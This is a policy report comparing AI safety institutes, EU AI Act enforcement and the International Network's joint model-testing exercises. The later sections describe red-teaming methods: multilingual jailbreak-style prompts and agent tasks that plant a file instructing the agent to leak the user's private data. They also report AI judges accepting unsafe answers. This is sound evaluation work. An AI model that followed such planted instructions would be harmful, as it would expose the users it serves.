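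Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. (The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission released in August 2026 belongs to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

Meta refused to sign the code but, like any provider that doesn't sign, still has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that such codes have limited legal effect and that signatories are not presumed to comply. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act.

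The benefits of signing the code are mostly practical. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines offer signatories more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code is voluntary, but a company that rejects it still has to satisfy the regulator, unlike a company that rejects a British testing agreement.

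### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive settings such as hiring and policing or in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the common description of it as a delay to the AI Act is only partly right.

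| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in sensitive settings | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

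The official reason for postponing the high-risk rules was that technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their national authorities. That is a capacity problem too, but at a different level of government from the AI Office.

The Omnibus also expanded the Office's duties and strengthened its exclusive responsibility for AI *systems* in which the same company or group of companies built both the product and the underlying model. A chatbot, for example, is a system, and the model that generates its answers is a component. The Office is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, which partly overlaps with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

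For these systems, officials can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. But they can enter only premises inside the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere. Christoph warned before the Omnibus passed that the added responsibilities would worsen the staff shortage.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office began supervising developers in August 2025, before it had enforcement powers. It collected information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as the "first tool of choice" and says they would continue, or even intensify, after the new powers took effect.

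The Office took its first compulsory step within a month, sending formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in Europe, so this date is probably more reliable than the 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

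Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal talks.

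Mätzler reports that the Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". For AI systems, the Omnibus uses "simple request" for a request that a company may ignore, though any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such exception and requires the provider to "supply the information requested", so the recipients could not safely treat the letters as optional.

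On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Because it is still building these environments, the Commission isn't yet ready to make full use of Article 92.

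On 2 December, Mätzler was still presenting the requests as the sign of active enforcement. No compulsory evaluation, ordered change or fine under these articles had been made public by then. An evaluation could be under way in private, since Article 92 doesn't oblige the Commission to announce one. Still, "fully enforced" overstates what happened in those four months, when the known formal action consisted of these requests.

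The Office has also opened channels for people outside government to report problems. Employees of model providers can report wrongdoing anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the provider. The public complaints tool is less useful for frontier AI because, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it doesn't accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models.

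### Whether legal authority is enough

The best argument for the EU's approach is that companies can't decline the difficult parts. British testers had no right to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when the company withheld it. In the EU, a provider that sells a model and refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. The requests to the 30 or more companies that had skipped the informal talks are a modest example of the same advantage, since an institute that depends on goodwill can do little when a company doesn't reply.

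Legal power can also influence companies before anyone uses it. Most of the relevant providers signed the code a year before the Commission could fine them, presumably in part because that deadline was approaching. Christoph sees a precedent in the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, then against other platforms. It fined nobody in the first year, but Christoph believes platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw it investigating. If so, the absence of AI fines by December 2026 is weak evidence about whether the powers will work.

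Corrective orders may be a bigger threat to companies than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-time fine.

Sceptics point to the shortage of skilled staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. Outside experts could help, and the scientific panel has 60 members. But the July rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible but awkward, because many of the best evaluators work with the developers.

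The shortage probably affects some powers more than others. A lawyer can see that a company hasn't published a training summary, but it takes a skilled engineer to judge whether a company has underestimated its model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. The Office is therefore likely to enforce the documentation rules first and most widely, even though the risks that led governments to create AI safety institutes mostly fall under the other rules. By contrast, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission might be tempted to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines.

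Political pressure could hold the Office back even if it had enough engineers. The Trump administration has repeatedly objected when EU digital laws affect American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that the administration will treat AI enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests. The New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical costs. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement of the act was not at the level he would like.

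American anger has not stopped the Commission from acting in other areas. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million over search results under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. That fine took no service away from European users, but withdrawing a leading AI model, the Commission's most powerful measure, would disrupt the many European businesses that use the model. The Commission therefore has reason to hesitate over a withdrawal, regardless of American anger.

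Both sides have a point, but the evidence so far supports what the sceptics say about capacity more than what they say about politics. The Office promptly used its simplest power, including against leading developers, most of which are American. It has yet to show that it can do the technically difficult part of its job. Even in the EU, one known offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos was voluntary, and Anthropic made it to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the AI Office could compel anyone.

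### France's institute beside the Office

National institutes could supply some of the skills the Office lacks, and Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The most obvious candidate is France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which the French government created in January 2025. It built on the evaluation centre that two national laboratories had announced the year before.

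INESIA is a partnership rather than a new agency. It links the two laboratories, Inria (computer science research) and LNE (product testing and measurement), with France's cybersecurity agency and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it together. Its tasks are to study risks to national security, evaluate AI models and support regulation.

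Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so INESIA can't use the act to demand a model from OpenAI, or even from the French developer Mistral. If a French market regulator suspects that a chatbot breaks the act, and the chatbot's developer also built the underlying model, the regulator generally has to ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

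France still has some influence over the Office. It sits on the AI Board, which the Office must consult before an evaluation. Its laboratories could apply to carry out evaluations for the Commission, though the Commission would have to consider any recent contracts they had with Mistral or another provider. INESIA can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission and study threats to French national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

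This division of labour makes it misleading to treat France and the EU as independent cases, although each has its own seat in the Network. INESIA has no power over developers partly because France has already handed that power to Brussels, whereas Britain's institute has none because Parliament never created such a power. The two national institutes would look the same in a table of legal powers, but the Commission could issue a binding order over a flaw that French testers find, while action on a British finding still depends on the developer's cooperation.

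## India, China, Kenya and Germany: later and less settled bodies

France formed its institute by linking bodies it already had. India and China chose the same approach at about the same time, and Germany also plans to start with existing agencies. Kenya has been in the Network since its first meeting, but it is unclear which Kenyan body does the work. India's institute still did not formally exist in the autumn of 2026, although Wählisch lists India and Kenya, alongside Britain and the United States, among the places with an AI safety institute.

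| | India | China | Kenya | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public step | Announced January 2025 | Launched February 2025 | Network member by November 2024 | Decision in June 2026 |
| Form | Hub and spokes, within a national AI programme | Association of existing institutions | Unclear | Virtual body at first |
| Staff | No public figure | No dedicated staff visible in June 2025 | Unclear | No public figure |
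| Money | No separate budget on record | No dedicated budget visible in June 2025 | Unclear | No public figure |
| Its own model tests | None on record | None, though some members run tests | Unclear | None on record |

### India: announced in 2025, still not constituted

The Indian government held a first consultation on an AI safety institute on 7 October 2024. According to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, officials said the institute would help set standards and guidelines but would not regulate, and that its frameworks would not be binding. Some participants wanted to place it in an academic institution to give it some independence from the ministry.

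The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, at the same event where it announced access to more than 18,000 GPUs. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model for the institute. The hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme run by the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY). The spokes are universities, research bodies and companies, which join by taking on projects.

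The best-documented figure for Indian spending on AI safety is ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees), but it is the five-year allocation for everything under the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" heading, not the institute's budget. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a minister's written answer to the upper house of parliament, gave the figure about six weeks before the government announced the institute. MeitY gave the same five-year figure to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which published it in March 2026 in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

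The allocation is about 0.2% of the mission's ₹10,372 crore. At the exchange rate Hindustan Times used in 2024, this is roughly £1.9 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Britain's institute gets about 160 times as much. The real gap is probably smaller, because Indian universities pay many of their researchers from other budgets.

The mission as a whole has also spent much less than planned. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission spent ₹19 crore in 2024–25 and the government cut its 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. With ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, the first three years add up to less than a fifth of the five-year total. These figures don't show how much went to safety.

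The safety money has paid for research projects, and MeitY listed eight in December 2024. They include work at IIT Jodhpur on making models "unlearn" information, a project on bias in healthcare systems, and an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Another, Track-LLM, is about assessing the transparency and risks of large language models. Judging by their titles, none of the eight tests whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

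Official descriptions of the institute from 2026 are hard to reconcile. In March, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already working to build AI safety and trust. Two months later the government advertised for a director who would finalise the institute's scope of work, recruit its team and get the hub-and-spoke model running (Digital India Corporation, *Director*, 2026). In October, 20 months after the institute was announced, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026).

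The government moved faster on committees. According to Mint's *AI governance*, the government set up one group in April 2026 to coordinate ministries and another to give technical and policy advice. A coordinating committee can meet as soon as ministries appoint existing officials, whereas a testing body has to compete with technology companies for staff.

### China: a counterpart for foreign institutes

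Of these four countries, only China has frontier or near-frontier developers of its own, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also has plenty of people who can test models, so a shortage of developers or testers does not explain why its institute is limited.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest examined it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found that it was a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget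 of its own.

CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. The Network had formed without China, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes, and foreign institutes had no obvious Chinese body to talk to. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues think the network structure also let the government avoid choosing among rival domestic groups. In 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's institute, and some had put up websites presenting themselves as such. The coalition also placed no new requirements on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership's priority was economic growth. Singer and colleagues still think several of the people behind it, including the computer scientist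 Andrew Yao, are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

CnAISDA had changed little by mid-2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still describes it as a network that does not evaluate models. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

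Some of its members do the testing. CAICT, an industry ministry research body, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and a new round of evaluations in 2026, which includes a measure of how autonomously AI can write code (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Singer and colleagues found that members tested for a range of risks, from whether a model damages China's image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and that the tests' quality was sometimes hard to judge.

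Other Chinese state bodies hold the binding powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the registration system that clears generative AI services, and it requires developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security rules, and the industry ministry influences technical standards. China therefore has a check on new AI services that neither Britain nor the EU has. But Singer and colleagues found that the assessments required by China's 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly meant to stop politically sensitive content. Official guidance from September 2025 does cover biological and chemical misuse and loss of control.

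Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who best understand frontier models have little power and the agencies with power have little capacity to evaluate them. It finds the same gap in the United States. Neither Britain's institute nor China's has legal powers, even though the Chinese state has far more control over its developers than the British state has over any developer.

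The difference in form has become a practical problem. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a communication channel on AI safety and incidents. Asia Society had already warned that an American agency and a Chinese network would be awkward technical counterparts, and hoped that talks would push China to concentrate its testing in fewer, stronger bodies.

### Kenya: a seat in the Network

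CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published before the Network's first meeting in San Francisco, lists ten initial members. Kenya is the only African country among them. Germany and Italy are not on the list, although both signed the founding statement in Seoul six months before the meeting.

CSIS lists members by country, and Wählisch counts Kenya as having an institute without naming one, so the Kenyan body's name, legal form, staff size and funding are unclear. Kenya's membership in the Network doesn't show that it has a dedicated institute, because several governments were members before they had announced one. A ministry could be attending meetings on Kenya's behalf, or a small technical team could be working under another name.

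Kenya may be interested in more than testing. According to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter article, it was also among the 29 countries that founded the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. A government with little money for AI has good reason to join any group that offers training or a say in the rules, so Kenya's seat in the Network reflects its diplomacy and does not prove that it has an institute.

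### Germany: a decision and a disputed remit

Germany has far more money and technical expertise than Kenya. It signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, did not approve an institute until June 2026. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, said the government had explicitly modelled it on Britain's institute.

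Germany's institute will begin as a virtual institution until the government finds a site, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it. For now it draws on experts from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency. When Wählisch wrote about it in September, the government had not yet decided its mandate, its relationship with other agencies, or what should happen when it finds a serious risk.

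Bitkom wants the institute to have a narrow research mandate, studying the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty and leaving regulation to others. Euro Security's *Germany's AI security needs its own centre of excellence* describes Bitkom's idea as an early-warning system for policymakers, especially useful for critical infrastructure such as energy and healthcare. According to Wählisch, researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a wider remit that also covers ethics, privacy, human control of AI, and its use by employers, hospitals, the police and other public bodies.

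Bitkom's members would rather not face another body examining their products, and a wider remit would create work for academic researchers in those fields, but both sides also have a reasonable argument. A new institute with few engineers could easily spread them too thinly, and other German authorities already deal with privacy and employment. But most Germans are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a hospital than in a cyberattack by a frontier model.

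The narrow mandate also depends more on early access to American models, which Germany lacks. An institute can study how German hospitals use AI without help from American developers. But to give early warning about the next frontier model, it needs access to that model before release, or at least a detailed account from someone who has tested it.

Germany's published plans fall between the two positions. According to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*, the institute will work on protecting AI systems from attack and on risks from the systems themselves, including unreliable results and unexpected behaviour. That remit is broader than national security but much narrower than one that includes ethics and employment.

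DFKI researchers and colleagues at other institutions have written a detailed concept for a German institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation. Wählisch is similarly concerned about overlap with the BSI, the Federal Network Agency and the EU AI Office. As in France, the institute would have to send a finding about a general-purpose model to Brussels before anyone could use EU rules to order a change.

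### How governments responded to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The concern was at least partly justified, since Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Governments learned of the model at about the same time, so their responses are useful to compare.

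Britain's institute was able to test the model. According to CERTAIN, the institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. British ministers could therefore ask their own staff what the model could do. The institute also tested later versions, including Mythos 5 in July, with mixed results for its own security.

The German government did not get access to Mythos at first, although the BSI was in contact with Anthropic. Newspapers and politicians debated whether criminals could use Mythos to attack German banks, and about two months after the announcement the National Security Council decided to found an institute. That was quick for public administration, but too late to help with Mythos. By September, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1, and four cities were still competing to host the institute.

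South Korea responded mainly with industrial policy. Its planned frontier programme would give it a domestic alternative if foreign developers withheld their models. But the government was already paying companies to build a national model before April, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was due to Mythos. The Korean institute's six evaluators also couldn't use a Korean frontier model to find out what an American one could do.

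In India, Shrivastava cited Mythos in October as one reason the country urgently needed regulation and guardrails. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. In early December the paper was not out, and the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

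Each government's options depended heavily on what it had built before April. Britain could respond with a test because it already had engineers, equipment and a working relationship with Anthropic, all of which Germany could only start to build. The shock brought the two countries closer in their stated aims and, eventually, in formal structure, since Germany is copying the British model. In the short run it probably widened the gap in skill, because British testers gained months of experience with a kind of model that Germany's future testers had not used.

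Money alone doesn't explain who got access. Germany could easily have afforded an institute in 2024 but chose not to found one. The American centre had a much smaller budget than Britain's but could deal with a developer in its own country. A German institute had been on the agenda since Seoul, and Mythos seems to have made ministers want to announce a proposal they could previously postpone.

### Whether a small or networked body is enough

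A country without frontier developers has good reasons not to copy Britain. Much of the British institute's work benefits other countries for free, because when a developer fixes a model after a British test, it becomes safer in Kenya and India too. A Kenyan team that repeated the test would spend scarce money to learn very little.

Small institutes can add more by testing what the large ones overlook, such as how models behave in Swahili or Tamil, which few testers in London speak. Universities in Kenya and India already have people who speak these languages, so a network can draw on them without competing for engineers on Silicon Valley salaries. Sahiba (2024) argued for such a network in *India's AI Safety Institute*, before the Indian institute existed, on the grounds that trust in AI depends on culture and social conditions as well as technology. Bigger budgets might not get small institutes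 early access to American models, since developers decide who gets access and the US government can overrule them.

The main objection is that a government may copy the form of an institute without its function, as researchers have found in other areas of policy in developing countries. Rudra Chaudhuri, an Indian foreign policy analyst, sets out much of this case in *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published in the Hindustan Times in October 2026. Chaudhuri writes that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models Indians use, so India will be unable to check the standards that foreign companies and institutes are now drawing up. India takes part in most of the forums where governments discuss the rules, but it has little to contribute without its own measurements.

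Chaudhuri's examples also show the limits of relying on Britain. British testers have no particular reason to examine a model built by an Indian start-up, or a system that the Indian army is considering for choosing targets. They report many findings confidentially to the developer, so other countries may get the repaired model without learning what was wrong with it. Relying on Britain also works only while Britain has access to the models, which it partly lost for a time in September 2026. In June, the American export order had cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models altogether. Asia Society suggests that this may push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, which an institute with testers could examine without anyone's permission.

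A network can do as much as its members can, provided someone has the authority and money to direct them. France's institute links laboratories that already evaluate AI, and several members of China's association test models even though the association doesn't. India's spokes have mostly done useful work on bias, privacy and explainability, but together they don't provide a testing service.

India's record is weak even by the more modest standard of testing what others overlook. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October that the country had not yet produced an AI safety benchmark of its own. Chaudhuri says work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that a benchmark's usefulness depends on the institution available to run it.

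It is too early to call the Indian institute a façade in Meyer and Rowan's sense, because slow hiring and a small budget would look much the same from outside as a lack of interest. The director's job description includes overseeing tests of AI systems that people in India use, which is the work that advocates of a local institute want most. If the government appoints a director and provides the staff to run those tests, the delay will have been a problem of capacity. Chaudhuri's criticism will be much harder to answer if the institute has a director and a seat at international meetings but still runs no tests.

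## The international network: shared tests and shared methods

Institutes have mostly grown alike because governments copied Britain or reacted to the same events. In the Network, they are trying to become alike by running tests together, comparing scores and agreeing on methods.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had ten members in July 2026, according to its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, Germany and India are not on the list. The Network publishes guidance and test results but has no binding authority, so its members are free to ignore both.

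The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new name also suggests a more modest aim, since governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on whether it is safe.

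In February 2026, NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement in the Network's discussions.

### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
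| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each half, unnamed |
| Tests | Maths, reading and a 14-language test | Harmful requests in ten languages | Tasks using software tools in nine languages, and hacking puzzles |
| Main graders | Software | One AI judge, checked by humans | Two AI judges and humans for fraud and leaks |

The exercises were mainly about how to test, and the institutes treated the models' results as secondary. For the pilot, they chose tests they knew were probably too easy for the model, to see what happened when three laboratories tested the same thing.

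The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported different scores for the same model on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American tests, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had told the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The institutes found that a range of scores from different approaches gave a fuller picture of what the model could do, and they didn't pick one score as correct.

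The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy breaches or copyright violations, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and an AI judge graded the answers. Staff at the institutes then checked the judge's grades in the languages they knew.

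On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against attempts to trick the model. The AI judge's grades differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu.

The problem is worse than those percentages suggest, because in the results that Japan broke down in detail, every mistake the judge made about safety was to accept an answer that human graders found unacceptable. The humans found 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, and the judge accepted 59 of those. An institute that relied on this judge alone would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers.

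The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but involved hazards such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Of the two AI judges, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

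These pass rates reflect both safety and skill, because an agent that refused or bungled a harmless task also failed. Poor skills could also help an agent pass. In Farsi, agents resisted some of the hidden instructions, apparently because they couldn't follow them. The Canadian graders therefore expect the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity half. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the Office's role. They gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles, then changed one part of the setup at a time. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output (a higher "temperature") hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F. The summary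 of findings wrongly names Model F as the one affected.

The reports on the second and third exercises list every member except the United States as a participant. However, the third exercise used the American centre's version of one of the two sets of puzzles.

### Why two laboratories get different scores

Two laboratories can test the same model with the same questions and get different results, because companies that host the model may run a compressed version or limit how much text it can read. The laboratories may also write different instructions, which were probably the main reason the American and British scores on SQuAD2.0 differed by more than nine points.

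Laboratories can easily overlook some model settings. In the third exercise, the testers ran both cybersecurity models at the same temperatures, but other settings already limited how varied Model F's output could be. That may explain why raising the temperature hardly affected Model F's output.

When a model uses tools, faults in the test environment can affect the results. In one hacking puzzle, agents were told to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that had corrected the file name would have rated the same model as more capable.

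Translation can change a prompt's meaning. One English prompt in the second exercise was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which is much more innocent.

Graders also have to decide what counts as a bad answer. When a model explained how someone might disable copyright protection, its English and French answers were similar, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Laws can also differ between countries. A test of copyright violations included T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the Canadian graders did not consider it a violation for a model to supply the poem.

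Finally, the laboratories have to turn many attempts into one score. Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set on some attempts but not on others. A puzzle that it solved three times in ten would earn 0.3 points if the attempts are averaged, but a full point if one success is enough. Both methods are legitimate, and they can produce very different scores from the same results.

In the pilot's maths test, GSM8K, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet the model scored 96.4% in the American tests and 89.9% in Singapore's. It scored 94.8% in the British tests.

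The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked out the final number. Suppose a question asks how many pencils a shop with three boxes of 12 and five loose ones has. The model calculates that the boxes hold 36 pencils, then adds five to get 41. If the length limit cuts the answer off after the first step, or the software picks out the wrong number, the laboratory records 36 and marks the model wrong.

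After the teams corrected these details, Singapore's score rose by about 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%, because Singapore had originally undercounted the model's correct answers. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 points to 1.6, a small but clear case of convergence with a known cause.

### What the members agreed

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting. Most would be hard to dispute. For example, evaluators should know why they are running a test and write their main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

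The best practice document that followed in July is more specific. It is for "third-party evaluators", the outside bodies that test models for businesses and governments, and covers only existing automated tests built by others. Its most concrete advice is to adjust instructions and settings on one part of the questions, with 70% to 80% as a starting point, and report results only on the rest. Otherwise evaluators could keep adjusting the setup until it happened to suit the questions they report on.

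The members also agreed that evaluators should always grade different models by the same criteria. Instructions can vary between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators should check AI judges against human graders on a sample of answers, run each question several times, and keep full records of the model version, host and settings.

Evaluators following this advice would compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap, which would probably have caught Singapore's error on the maths test. The advice would not necessarily have removed the differences on SQuAD2.0, because laboratories with different aims can still write different instructions, as long as they document them.

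The document leaves out how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much AI helps a person do harm, and most of what is special about testing agents. The last three are the subjects closest to the dangers that led governments to create institutes, and the British institute works on all of them. The members have therefore agreed on the more routine part of testing first, which is a sensible place to start. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

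Two of the questions the document leaves open matter most to the poorer members: whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. France's institute took up the second question in a separate post, which recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. Canada's contribution, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, favours publishing as much as possible, apart from details that would help someone misuse a model or spoil a test.

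The July document builds mostly on a draft guide from NIST and refers readers to it throughout. NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of the American centre's work. The members are partly converging on the centre's methods, even though it has far less money than the British institute and took no part in two of the three exercises. It seems to have gained this influence by writing standards early.

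### How Singapore gained influence

Singapore's institute has also been more influential than its size would suggest. The government set up the Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million in 2022, before any country had an AI safety institute, and later made it the national AI safety institute. At recent exchange rates, that is about half of Britain's current annual budget for its institute.

Singapore gained influence by taking on work that the other members needed done. It helped lead the pilot, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists it first among the leaders of the second exercise. In that exercise, Singapore ran the tests, wrote the instructions for human graders and analysed the results. Whoever writes the grading instructions strongly influences what counts as an acceptable answer. The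 other institutes could still object, and their discussions led to a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label.

Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, has also spread through this work. The July document lists Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as tools evaluators can use, and it refers them to a Singaporean guide for testing applications. That same month, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argued for more work on complete applications, since most people encounter AI through them.

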